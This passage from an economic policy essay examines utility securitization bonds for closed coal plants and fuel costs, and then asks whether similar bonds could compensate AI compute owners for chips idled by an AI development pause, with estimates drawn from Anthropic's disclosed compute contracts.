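Liberty expected customers to save $93 million over 20 years from closing Asbury, an average of about $4.7 million a year. The bonds did not bring the closure forward, so they saved customers only the $11 million to $15 million on financing. If they had brought it forward by three years, their value to customers would have roughly doubled, before counting any reduction in pollution.

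Published savings figures often combine savings from cheaper financing with savings from cheaper power, as PNM's forecast of $6.87 a month did. The split will vary from plant to plant. At a plant that is still cheap to run, nearly all of the saving would come from financing, and closing it might raise bills.

The savings stated in a financing order are also only forecasts. *Mitigating Stranded Asset Risks to Utility Customers*, a 2023 NARUC report for state regulators, reviewed orders from Indiana, Michigan and Missouri. Liberty didn't sell Missouri's first coal bonds until January 2024, but Daily Energy Insider described these orders as cases where utilities "successfully reduced costs for customers."

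### Triple-A bonds that pay like weaker ones

Critics argue that customers would have saved more if the bonds had sold at a better price. Investors judge that price by the spread, the extra interest a bond pays over a US Treasury bond of similar length. A triple-A bond should have a small spread. Saber plotted the spreads on ratepayer-backed bonds lasting 20 years or more and argues that they are now closer to those of bonds rated A or BBB, two or three letter grades below triple-A.

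In Cleco's sale, for example, about $100 million of the bonds had an average life of 5.4 years and a spread of 0.68 percentage points. The other $205 million had an average life of 15.5 years and a spread of 0.95 points. On Saber's trend line for triple-A corporate bonds, the spreads would have been about 0.21 and 0.33 points. The difference costs Cleco's customers about $22 million over the life of the bonds.

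Customers probably couldn't have saved all of that. Very few companies have a triple-A rating, and investors can easily resell the bonds of a company as large as Johnson & Johnson. A $305 million issue from a Louisiana utility is harder to sell quickly, so its buyers reasonably want a higher yield. Saber also earns its money by advising commissions on how to get better prices.

The critics put much of the blame on Bloomberg, whose indexes bond funds use to decide what to buy. In 2022 Bloomberg moved ratepayer-backed bonds out of its corporate category and into asset-backed securities, which are repaid from a pool of financial assets such as car loans. Many managers of corporate bond funds then had less reason to buy them. With fewer buyers, a utility has to offer more interest.

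PG&E sold bonds in both May and July of that year. Between the two sales, its spread rose from 1.60 points to 1.95, while the spread on Johnson & Johnson's bonds fell from 0.88 to 0.69, according to Wall Street Journal figures in *Utility Recovery Bond Classification Resolution* (2024) from NASUCA, the national association of state consumer advocates. The gap between them grew by about half a point, which a general fall in bond prices can't explain.

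A glut of ratepayer-backed bonds may have led investors to want more interest in 2022, when utilities sold $21.2 billion of them, about nine times as much as in 2021. But sales had dropped to $3.8 billion by 2024, and Cleco still paid a large premium in March 2025. That makes the critics' explanation more convincing, although it doesn't show how much of the premium comes from the label.

NASUCA's *SEC URB Letter* (2025), which two governors and several state regulators also signed, cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that the new classification added more than $3 billion in interest on bonds sold from 2022 through 2024. That estimate looks high. Utilities sold about $32 billion of the bonds in those years. If the bonds stay outstanding for an average of 12 years, $3 billion equals an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest a year, which is more than the gap between Cleco's bonds and triple-A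 corporate bonds.

For the coal plants, the general rise in interest rates raised borrowing costs more than the label did. The Karn bonds pay about 3.5 percentage points more than Consumers Energy forecast, several times what the label could plausibly add. The label is still worth fixing because regulators can do something about it, but not about the level of interest rates.

### Corporate bonds or asset-backed securities?

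Bloomberg, a private company, can classify bonds as it likes, but the official classification comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, whose staff have not been consistent. In 1997 they told PG&E that its charge, which could vary to cover the payments, seemed "much more analogous to a normal corporate debt offering." Guidance in July 2024 and May 2025 took the opposite view. *Utility Recovery Bond Players Argue They're Not ABS* (Ivey, 2025) reports that the SEC says it has considered some of these bonds asset-backed for years, so the guidance was less of a reversal than it sounds.

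The dispute is over the definition of an asset-backed security, which is repaid mainly from a "self-liquidating" financial asset. Such an asset, by its own terms, turns into cash within a finite period. A car loan fits because the borrower owes set payments until a set date. The governors and regulators argue that the right to charge electricity customers doesn't fit, because the money arrives only if the utility stays in business and the true-up keeps changing the charge.

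The other side also has a reasonable case, because the right to the charge exists only to produce cash for bondholders and ends once they are paid, and the special-purpose entity has no other business. Either reading is defensible on the wording alone. The critics are more persuasive about the purpose of the rules, which is to help investors judge the loans in a pool, since buyers of ratepayer-backed bonds mostly need to judge a state's law and a utility's customer base.

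In July 2026, SEC staff agreed that certain bonds repaid from a data center's income are not asset-backed securities, according to Mondaq's *SEC Moves Quickly To Confirm A Familiar Exchange Act ABS Test*. The applicants had argued that a data center is a physical asset that outlasts the bonds. The decision doesn't settle the matter for ratepayer-backed bonds, because the right to collect a bond charge isn't a physical asset and doesn't outlast the bonds.

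Eight governors, including those of Colorado, Michigan and New Mexico, asked the SEC in September 2024 to reconsider. They said calling the bonds asset-backed "defies common sense," Colorado Politics (2024) reported. NARUC and NASUCA passed resolutions supporting them that November.

Utilities are divided over how the SEC should classify the bonds. Ivey says issuers want corporate treatment, but the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, has asked the SEC to keep the present classification, according to Sturgis (2026) in *Utility group EEI backs recovery bond reclassification that drives up electric bills*. Utilities have little to gain from fighting the classification, since customers pay the interest and a delay would postpone the cash utilities receive.

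Kentucky Power's January 2024 financing order required the company to sell its ratepayer-backed bonds as corporate debt. A year later, SEC staff told it to remove language suggesting that the bonds weren't asset-backed. The company asked its state commission to amend the order, and the commission agreed two weeks later. Arguing with the SEC staff instead would have risked interest rates rising in the meantime.

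In September 2025 the SEC (2025) requested comments on its definition of an asset-backed security in a release that also covered mortgage bonds. According to the National Law Review, the SEC used utility bonds as an example of how nearly identical securities can face different reporting rules. NASUCA's *Comment on SEC Concept Release on Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities* (2025) called the reclassification "inaccurate." Sturgis wrote in September 2026 that the SEC was still taking comments. The SEC's *Submit Public Comments* page, updated October 1, listed no open request or proposed rule on the subject.

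### Virginia's fuel bonds

Utilities have also used these bonds for costs unrelated to closing coal plants. In September 2026, Virginia's regulators let Dominion Energy issue bonds for about $922 million of fuel costs that its rates had not covered over roughly the previous year. This was the second such approval since 2023, and the bonds add interest costs for customers, as Paullin (2026) reports in *Virginia regulators approve Dominion's fuel cost recovery, securitization*.

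Dominion's customers would normally repay a fuel shortfall within 12 months, but they will now take seven years. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, which favors a faster move away from fossil fuels, argues in *Dominion fuel cost securitizations obscure the real cost of gas generation* (2026) that spreading out the payments hides how expensive gas power is. It points out that people who move to the area later will pay for fuel burned before they arrived, and that another jump in gas prices could lead to more bonds.

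The usual argument for the bonds, that customers would otherwise pay more, is true of next year's bills but not of the total over seven years. If the bonds paid 5 percent with level payments, customers would owe about $159 million a year instead of $922 million at once, and some households would badly need that relief. Over the seven years, customers would pay about $1.12 billion, or $193 million more than the fuel cost.

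The reply is much stronger for a coal plant, because the bonds can spare customers years of paying a return to shareholders. Utilities earn no profit on fuel, so when customers repay fuel costs within a year, bonds remove hardly any return. Fuel bonds are only a loan to customers, and some households need that loan much more than others.

The loans can also overlap. If Dominion had a similar shortfall every three years and borrowed for seven years each time, its customers would soon be repaying two or three sets of bonds at once while also paying for their current fuel. A regulator worried about a sudden increase in bills could instead spread the shortfall over two or three years without issuing bonds, which would make the increase smaller and reduce the overlap between debts. Customers who saw the full cost of a year of high gas prices might also push harder for the batteries, renewable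 power and efficiency programs that IEEFA recommends.

Kentucky Power wants to use bonds for future costs, including new gas generation and a cooling tower at its Mitchell coal plant in West Virginia, according to Louisville Public Media. A bill introduced in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) defined "environmental control costs" to include a utility's expected spending to comply with clean-air law. That definition would let utilities borrow against customers' bills for the kind of pollution controls that left Asbury and Boswell with such large balances.

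Bonds would make equipment such as a new cooling tower at an old coal plant cheaper to finance, but customers would have to repay the full cost even if the plant closed a few years later. A commission that approved the bonds would give up its power to disallow the cost before anyone knew how long the tower would be useful. When a plant has already closed, the commission at least knows what it is asking customers to pay for.

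## What compute owners would lose in an AI pause

The loss from an AI pause would depend on what the pause banned and how long it lasted, and who bore it would depend on private contracts. There would be no equivalent of the balance on a utility's books, which a commission starts from when it refinances a closed coal plant.

The most detailed public evidence on those contracts comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had to tell investors about its commitments before it listed its shares in November 2026. It rents most of its computing power from compute owners, the companies that own AI chips or the data centers that house them. By November 10 it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September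 30, 2026.

The larger figure overstates what Anthropic's suppliers would lose in a pause, because they haven't yet delivered much of the capacity. A supplier that cancelled orders for chips it hadn't paid for would lose its expected profit, but not the price of the chips. Adding up every company's exposure would also count some losses more than once, because the same chips can be an obligation for Anthropic, future revenue for a cloud company and collateral for a bank.

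### Who would bear the loss

The table shows five of Anthropic's largest deals. The terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except the Google figure, which comes from a later filing described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
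| Broadcom (chip leases) | about $161 billion | five years per lease | Only after a default |
| Google | at least $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |

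Most of these contracts put the loss on Anthropic. If it spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. A pause would therefore hurt Amazon mainly if Anthropic ran out of money. Only SpaceXAI's exit, of those in the table, would clearly cover a government-ordered pause. A court might excuse a buyer if the law banned everything the buyer could do with the chips, but the buyer's case would be weak if it could still use them to serve customers.

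The SpaceXAI contract puts more of the loss on the owner. At full delivery Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, so three months' notice would cost it roughly $9 billion. SpaceXAI would then need to find another customer for the chips during a pause. The original deal, for $1.25 billion a month, already included the 90-day exit, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026).

Banks and investment funds own some of the chips through leasing companies. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the difference. For example, if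 $10 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the leasing company's backers would lose the other $2.75 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a vehicle of this kind with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

The chips could sell for a low price in a pause. They are TPUs, Google's specialized chips, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that they would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

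Specialist chip-rental firms have less room for error than the big cloud companies. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, expected to pay $860 million to $950 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of its revenue, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*. It forecast adjusted operating income of only $200 million to $260 million. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* reports that the company had about $104 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June, but part of that depends on delivering capacity it hasn't built.

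CoreWeave's lenders would share the losses. If CoreWeave defaults on its $8.5 billion loan, the lenders can take only the collateral. CoreWeave also raised more than $10 billion in unsecured debt and convertible bonds, which are not backed by specific chips.

Lenders have recently accepted more risk. Customer contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type lasted as long as the debt. Its $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 lasts about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three, according to CoreWeave's law firm, Kirkland (2026). If a two-year pause began a year into the loan, the average contract would expire as the pause ended. CoreWeave would then have two years of debt left to repay and would have to find new customers for aging chips.

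Investors in data-center buildings would have more time than chip owners to recover from a pause. Cape Fear Advisors' tally of Anthropic's deals includes a 20-year lease, recorded by the data-center company TeraWulf, for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus. A two-year pause would take up a tenth of that lease, but two-fifths of the life of a chip that lasts five years. The landlord's main risk would be that its tenant failed.

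### Training only, or serving customers too

Anthropic could keep selling its existing products under a ban on training new models. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers, up to 7 percent to free use of Claude, and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use.

Many of the training chips could switch to serving customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads." In the third quarter, customers wanted more than it could supply, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices than under its long contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Chips freed from training could replace some of that short-term computing.

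Customers might not want all of the extra capacity, though. Anthropic could roughly triple the compute available to users by moving all of its compute to serving. If its rivals did the same, prices would fall sharply. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* that even a 90 percent price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI if use keeps growing at its current pace. But some of that growth presumably comes from better models, which a pause would prevent.

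More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. In a worldwide pause, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, so older models might keep selling. If only American companies paused, Chinese developers could take many of those customers. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models, some of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

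Capacity still on order would be the harder problem for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The company was counting on growth to cover the difference, and a training pause could slow that growth even if sales didn't fall.

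A ban on serving existing models would be far worse. Anthropic would lose nearly all its revenue and still owe most of the money. According to UA.News, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover its obligations of $70.7 billion in the first year and about eight months of the next, since they average about $117 billion a year after the first year through 2030. The estimate leaves out salaries and the money from Anthropic's share sale, and it assumes that banks wouldn't withdraw their credit. It suggests that a two-year ban on serving could leave Anthropic's suppliers with some of the loss.

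Anthropic's customers could leave before then. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of the company's revenue depends on use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or quit with little or no notice. Anthropic warns in the filing that even slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

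A pause could also leave most chips in use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to limits on computing power. A developer blocked from training its next model could use the same chips to do safety research, train smaller models or serve paying customers.

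### How long a pause might last

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. Two years is therefore a reasonable length for an example, but a complete two-year halt would be much harsher than what he wants. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training," and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

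In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the US seeks an international deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which could outlast the chips now in use.

The pauses of 2026 were much narrower. In August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, it announced a broader training pause that would last until it was confident in new safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*).

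Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It held back the general release of some newer models, but others went on sale as usual. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company could check the original date or the delay.

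Nobody appears to have compensated either developer or its suppliers. The developers chose these pauses, and suppliers with contracts like Amazon's would be paid whether or not the chips were in use. Customers were asking for more capacity than Anthropic had, so a six-week delay may have left few chips idle.

### A $10 billion cluster, idle for two years

Suppose a company buys a $10 billion cluster of AI chips and a two-year pause starts the day it switches them on. The company spreads the cost evenly over five years, the length of Anthropic's Broadcom leases, and needs to earn 8 percent a year on the money it hasn't yet recovered.

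In the first year, the owner loses $2 billion of depreciation and $800 million of return. In the second, it loses another $2 billion of depreciation but only $640 million of return, because the balance has fallen to $8 billion. The two-year total is $5.44 billion, more than half the price of the cluster.

Depreciation accounts for $4 billion of that, so the rate of return matters less than it does for a power plant. In the earlier example of a new $1 billion coal plant, the first year's return was almost four times the depreciation. The cluster's loss would rise only to about $5.6 billion if its investors wanted a 9 percent return, the standard rate on notes Anthropic can issue to Broadcom to cover its lease payments.

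The $5.44 billion assumes that the chips earn nothing and lose value as fast as the accounts say. More generally:

loss = fall in the chips' value + return on the money tied up − earnings from permitted work

Earnings here means what is left after paying for electricity and other running costs. The table changes one assumption at a time. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| What happens during the pause | Fall in value | Lost return | Earnings | Loss |
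|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, normal depreciation | 4.0 | 1.44 | 0 | 5.44 |
| Idle, value falls half as fast | 2.0 | 1.52 | 0 | 3.52 |
| Idle, chips keep their full value | 0 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Chips serve existing models and earn half the usual amount | 4.0 | 1.44 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

If the chips keep their full value, the pause only postpones their five working years. The owner has $10 billion tied up for two years and loses a return of 8 percent of the full price each year, slightly more than in the first row. If the chips serve existing models and earn enough to cover depreciation and return, the owner loses nothing.

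Idle chips suffer less wear, but they still lose value when better ones come out. CoreWeave's finance chief said in the summer that the company had kept up its prices on older Nvidia systems, which suggests that chips can hold their value well, at least during a shortage like the one at the time. A pause on training would put many chips on the rental market at once, which could lower their value, but it might also slow the development of the new chips that make old ones obsolete.

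The owner's loss depends as much on the length of the pause as on its scope. If the cluster depreciated normally and no use were permitted, its owner would lose about $320 million in a six-week pause and $2.8 billion in a year. After five years, the owner would have lost the whole $10 billion plus $2.4 billion of return. The loss on that cluster would then stop growing, and nobody would have had much reason to replace it.

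### Why this isn't like a coal plant's balance

When a commission lets a utility recover a coal plant's undepreciated balance, it has usually had years of rate cases to review whether the spending was prudent. No regulator approved the cost of the $10 billion cluster; a compute owner decides how many chips to buy, what to pay and how quickly to depreciate them. No regulator has set the owner's return either, and the 8 percent in the example is an assumption.

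AI customers, unlike a utility's captive ones, don't owe the cost of the chips. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue from customers, a little over 1 percent of the spending it had agreed to by November. Its promises to suppliers are much firmer, but they bind only Anthropic, which can go bankrupt, and not households.

Unlike utilities, compute owners can choose their customers and keep whatever they earn, so they have a weaker claim to protection when an investment goes wrong. Anthropic also warned its investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue.

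Compute owners would have a better case if the government ordered the pause. Many coal plants became uneconomic because of cheaper power, but a ban could idle chips that customers still wanted to rent. Even then, someone would have to estimate what the chips would have earned, a forecast much like the one behind the Palisades contract buyout. Unlike a coal plant's owner, who gives up the plant for good, a compute owner could use its chips again when the pause ended, possibly when demand was high.

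## Could a similar bond pay compute owners, and who would repay it

A government could borrow money to compensate compute owners and repay it over ten years, much as utility customers repay the cost of a closed coal plant. Borrowing would be easier than securing repayment, because nobody yet owes compute owners for idle chips. A law would first have to require someone to pay.

### What others have proposed

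Plans for slowing AI development contain little about paying chip owners. The most specific plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs and require monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

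Under the plan, governments could buy chips. Owners could also keep their chips in a monitored facility and use them for permitted work, perhaps with subsidized electricity as a reward. Governments could buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. The passage on compensation includes no prices or source of funding.

Scher and colleagues expect payments to help mainly with small clusters. They rate payments as very useful for collecting clusters of 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but do not rate them as useful at 10,000 or more, presumably because large data centers are so hard to hide that their owners' cooperation matters little. Large data centers could stay privately owned and keep running older models, so many of their owners would lose less than the owner of an idle cluster.

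Other plans would try to leave few chips idle. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a developer that cuts research on more capable models from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent and raises the share serving customers from 19 percent to 51 percent. The idle share stays at 7 percent. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. These incentives could include payments, but their summary names no payer or amount.

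Money could also go to someone other than the owners. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the US agrees to slow down under Chinese monitoring, and China may also get older AI models or a share of the gains from US growth. Senator Mark Kelly's office has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which the AI industry would support, to pay for things like worker training. In June 2026, Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that senior officials had discussed having AI companies give shares to the public. The fund and the share plan would move money from AI companies to the public, the opposite of a buyout.

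No published plan appears to use bonds to pay compute owners, so the design and figures below are original and untested. They apply the coal bonds' methods to a hypothetical $10 billion cluster that sits idle for two years.

### A new debt fails the savings test

The owner of that cluster loses about $5.44 billion. Borrowing the whole amount for ten years at 5 percent would cost $0.70 billion a year, or $7.05 billion in total.

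Without the bonds, the payers would owe nothing, so a commission that discounted the payments at 7.4 percent, as Michigan's did for Karn, would find that the bonds cost the payers a net $4.9 billion.

A sponsor could make the bonds look better by assuming that the public must compensate the owner anyway, at the 8 percent return the owner wanted to earn. Bonds at 5 percent would then appear to save about $0.7 billion, but only by taking for granted that the public should pay, which is in dispute.

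The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If a court ruled that a pause was a taking, taxpayers would owe compute owners compensation, and bonds could spread the cost. But the law on temporary bans is unsettled. According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that courts must decide case by case whether a temporary halt to development is a taking. The law firm Vorys says courts may consider how long the restriction lasts, how much it costs the owner, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. Repeated extensions can strengthen an owner's claim.

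A two-year ban on training would probably be hard to challenge on these grounds, because owners would keep their chips and could still rent them out for other work. Owners would have a better case if the government banned all use and kept renewing the ban.

Companies are already making such claims. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit that seeks $100 million over a data-center moratorium in Hill County, Texas. According to Lawfare, the AI developer xAI argued that a California law requiring it to publish information about its training data took its trade secrets without compensation. Unless a court rules that a pause is a taking, whether to compensate compute owners is a political choice.

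### What could replace each part of a coal bond

Investors trust the coal bonds because few households can stop buying electricity from the grid. AI customers can leave much more easily. Congress could tax every sale of AI services to Americans, including sales by foreign companies, but someone who ran a free model on their own computer would not pay the tax. If half of the taxable sales disappeared, a true-up would double the rate on the rest, which would drive away more customers. A ban on serving existing models would eliminate the sales being taxed. Compute bonds would therefore need either a much broader tax or a government guarantee.

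Compute owners have no regulator-reviewed balance, so a compensation board would have to start from their invoices. It could take the purchase price, subtract depreciation over five years, add a fixed return and deduct whatever the chips earned from permitted work. The government should publish the formula before any pause so that owners can't later argue for the depreciation schedule that pays them most.

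The board would also need to know which chips exist. The draft treaty would require each country to list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its large clusters, and to update the list every 90 days. A similar register would help the board avoid paying twice for the same chip.

Amazon and Anthropic might still both claim compensation for the same idle chips. K&L Gates suggests that contracts state who controls any claim for government compensation. The board would also have to check who lost money, because a supplier still collecting its rent has lost very little.

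**The non-impairment pledge.** The states' pledges are backed by the constitutional ban on impairing contracts, which doesn't apply to Congress. Bondholders could still sue the federal government for breaking its promise or taking their property, but investors would probably prefer a simple Treasury guarantee. The guarantee should cover only the bonds, because Congress would need to remain free to end the pause.

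**Proof of closure.** A coal plant can stay open even after its closure is approved, as J.H. Campbell did, and an idle cluster would be much easier to restart. Its owner could start using it again on the day the pause ended, or secretly before then. The government would therefore need to pay for verified idle time.

That looks feasible for large sites. About 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. At 2025 prices, $10 billion would have bought about 320,000 H100s, which draw roughly 224 megawatts at full power, so electricity meter readings would reveal a lot about whether the chips were running.

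A cluster that was allowed to do some kinds of work would be harder to check. Under the full version of Dean and Larsen's proposal, companies would log the computing time each job uses, and an auditor would verify the records. They argue that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. An error of that size in a compensation claim on the $10 billion cluster would amount to about $330 million.

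Michigan requires a utility to use the proceeds of its coal bonds to retire its debt or equity. A similar rule would matter for compute bonds, because an owner could otherwise spend its compensation on more chips. The law could require owners to first repay the lenders who financed the idle cluster, and bar them from buying restricted chips with the rest.

### Who would repay the bonds

The burden on the payers depends mostly on how many clusters the government compensates. The table shows the cost for the $10 billion cluster and, in the last column, for a program covering all 2025 spending on AI and data centers by Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, assuming the same percentage loss. Data & Society (2026) put that spending at about $342 billion. Both columns assume that US utilities sell about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year.

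| | $10 billion cluster | Five companies' 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over a two-year pause | $5.44 billion | about $186 billion |
| Yearly payment for ten years | $0.70 billion | about $24 billion |
| If electricity customers paid, per megawatt-hour | $0.18 | about $6 |
| For a household using 658 kilowatt-hours a month | 12 cents a month | about $4 a month |
| As a share of Anthropic's revenue, at its annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 | 1% | 35% |

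The larger program is only a rough estimate. Some of the $342 billion went to buildings, which outlast chips, and some was probably spent abroad. But the figure leaves out smaller companies and chips bought in other years, and spending has grown since 2025. If owners could earn half the usual amount from their chips during the pause, the yearly payment would fall to about $12 billion.

**Electricity customers** would be the easiest group to collect from, but charging them would be the hardest to justify because most of Karn's customers have no connection to Anthropic's chips. The larger program would add about $4 to a typical Michigan household's monthly bill, compared with about $2.66 for the Karn bonds, which cover money that customers already owed.

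Many customers are also paying more because of data centers. The consultancy E3 estimated that growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers, caused roughly half of a recent rise in the cost of reserving power plants on PJM, the country's largest regional grid (cited in Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, 2026). Kelly insists in the proposal that the grid costs of new data centers "can't fall on the utility bills of families and small businesses." It would be odd to charge those families again when the data centers shut down.

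A pause could raise ratepayers' bills even without a bond if utilities had built power plants and lines for data centers that then stopped buying electricity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a tariff that requires large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they don't use it. Critics say this protection has flaws. Where the tariff works, the owner of an idle data center still pays most of its share of grid costs, which increases the owner's loss and any claim for compensation.

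**A levy on AI and cloud services** would come closer to charging the people who benefit from the chips. A levy of 1 percent on one large developer's revenue would be enough for a single cluster. The larger program would need a levy of about 7 percent on $340 billion of yearly sales, which is five times Anthropic's. The government would also have to decide what counts as AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a search engine whose results indirectly produce data for training AI models. Taxing all cloud services would avoid the need to define AI, but it would also make users of other services, such as a hospital that stores its records online, help pay for idle AI chips.

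**AI developers** are the natural choice for anyone who thinks the companies that created the risk should pay to reduce it. The government could charge each one according to how much compute it had used for training. But a bond repaid by a handful of companies would be much less secure than the Long Island bonds, where no customer accounted for as much as 2 percent of revenue. A pause would also strain the developers' finances just when they had to make the payments. Google, which is both a developer and a compute owner, would partly be paying itself, and Anthropic would already have to pay its suppliers for chips it couldn't use.

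**Federal taxpayers** are numerous and can't easily leave, and if a pause reduced a danger to everyone, it would be fair for everyone to contribute. But there would be little reason to copy the coal bonds, because the Treasury can borrow more cheaply directly. Cleco's shorter bonds paid 0.68 percentage points more than Treasury bonds. Avoiding that premium on a $5.44 billion loan would save about $23 million a year.

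The main obstacle is political. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* calls on the federal government to rule out rescuing the industry. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, also said there would be no bailout, according to Stocktwits' *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*. But he was talking about companies that failed in the market, and a company the government had ordered to stop would have a better claim. Taxpayers could ask for shares in return, though Semafor found most of the industry unenthusiastic about giving the government a stake.

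The best combination is probably for the Treasury to borrow the money and repay as much as it can from a levy on AI services. If sales fell short, taxpayers would cover the difference, so the government wouldn't have to keep raising the levy on a shrinking number of customers.

### Would paying owners make a pause easier?

An owner facing a $5.44 billion loss has good reason to fight a pause in Congress and the courts, or to move its chips to a country outside the agreement. Compensation would weaken that reason. If the government paid in installments, an owner caught breaking the rules would also lose the remaining payments.

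Waiting could make a pause more expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they widely agree that they should, or may be able to do so only with great economic, political or social harm. One reason is that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Payments could persuade some owners in these countries to register their chips, and Scher and colleagues think compensation works best for small clusters.

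Compensation would do less to win over the leading AI developers. A regulated utility can earn only a limited profit from a coal plant, so repaying the plant's remaining balance covers most of what the utility gives up. An AI developer hopes to earn far more than its chips cost. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth around $1 trillion on the stock market. A company that expects to win the race to build the most capable AI won't stop in exchange for the depreciation on its chips, and no government is likely to pay for the profits it hopes to make. The banks and chip-rental firms behind the developers have less to gain from the race, so compensation would appeal more to them.

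A promise of compensation would encourage companies to buy too many chips. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a two-year pause will start as soon as its $10 billion cluster is ready. The expected loss is $544 million, which adds more than 5 percent to the cluster's effective cost. If the government promises to cover the loss, the public bears that cost instead of the owner. Each new cluster would also increase the compensation owed for a pause, making the government less likely to order one.

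The AI industry may already be building too much. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* argues that overinvestment occurs because a few companies own or invest in both AI models and the infrastructure behind them.

The government could discourage owners from rushing to buy chips by refusing to compensate them for any they ordered after lawmakers introduced the bill. Owners might still rush if they saw the bill coming, so the law could also cover only part of their loss. Covering half would cut the yearly cost in the example to about $0.35 billion and give owners a reason to buy carefully.

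Charging owners in advance would deal with the incentive more directly. At a 10 percent risk, a fair insurance premium on the cluster would be the same $544 million. But nobody knows the real odds, and a national pause would hit every cluster at once. If the pause came early, the insurance fund would hold only a small part of what it owed. The government could borrow the rest and repay it from later premiums, though a long pause would leave few new clusters to charge.

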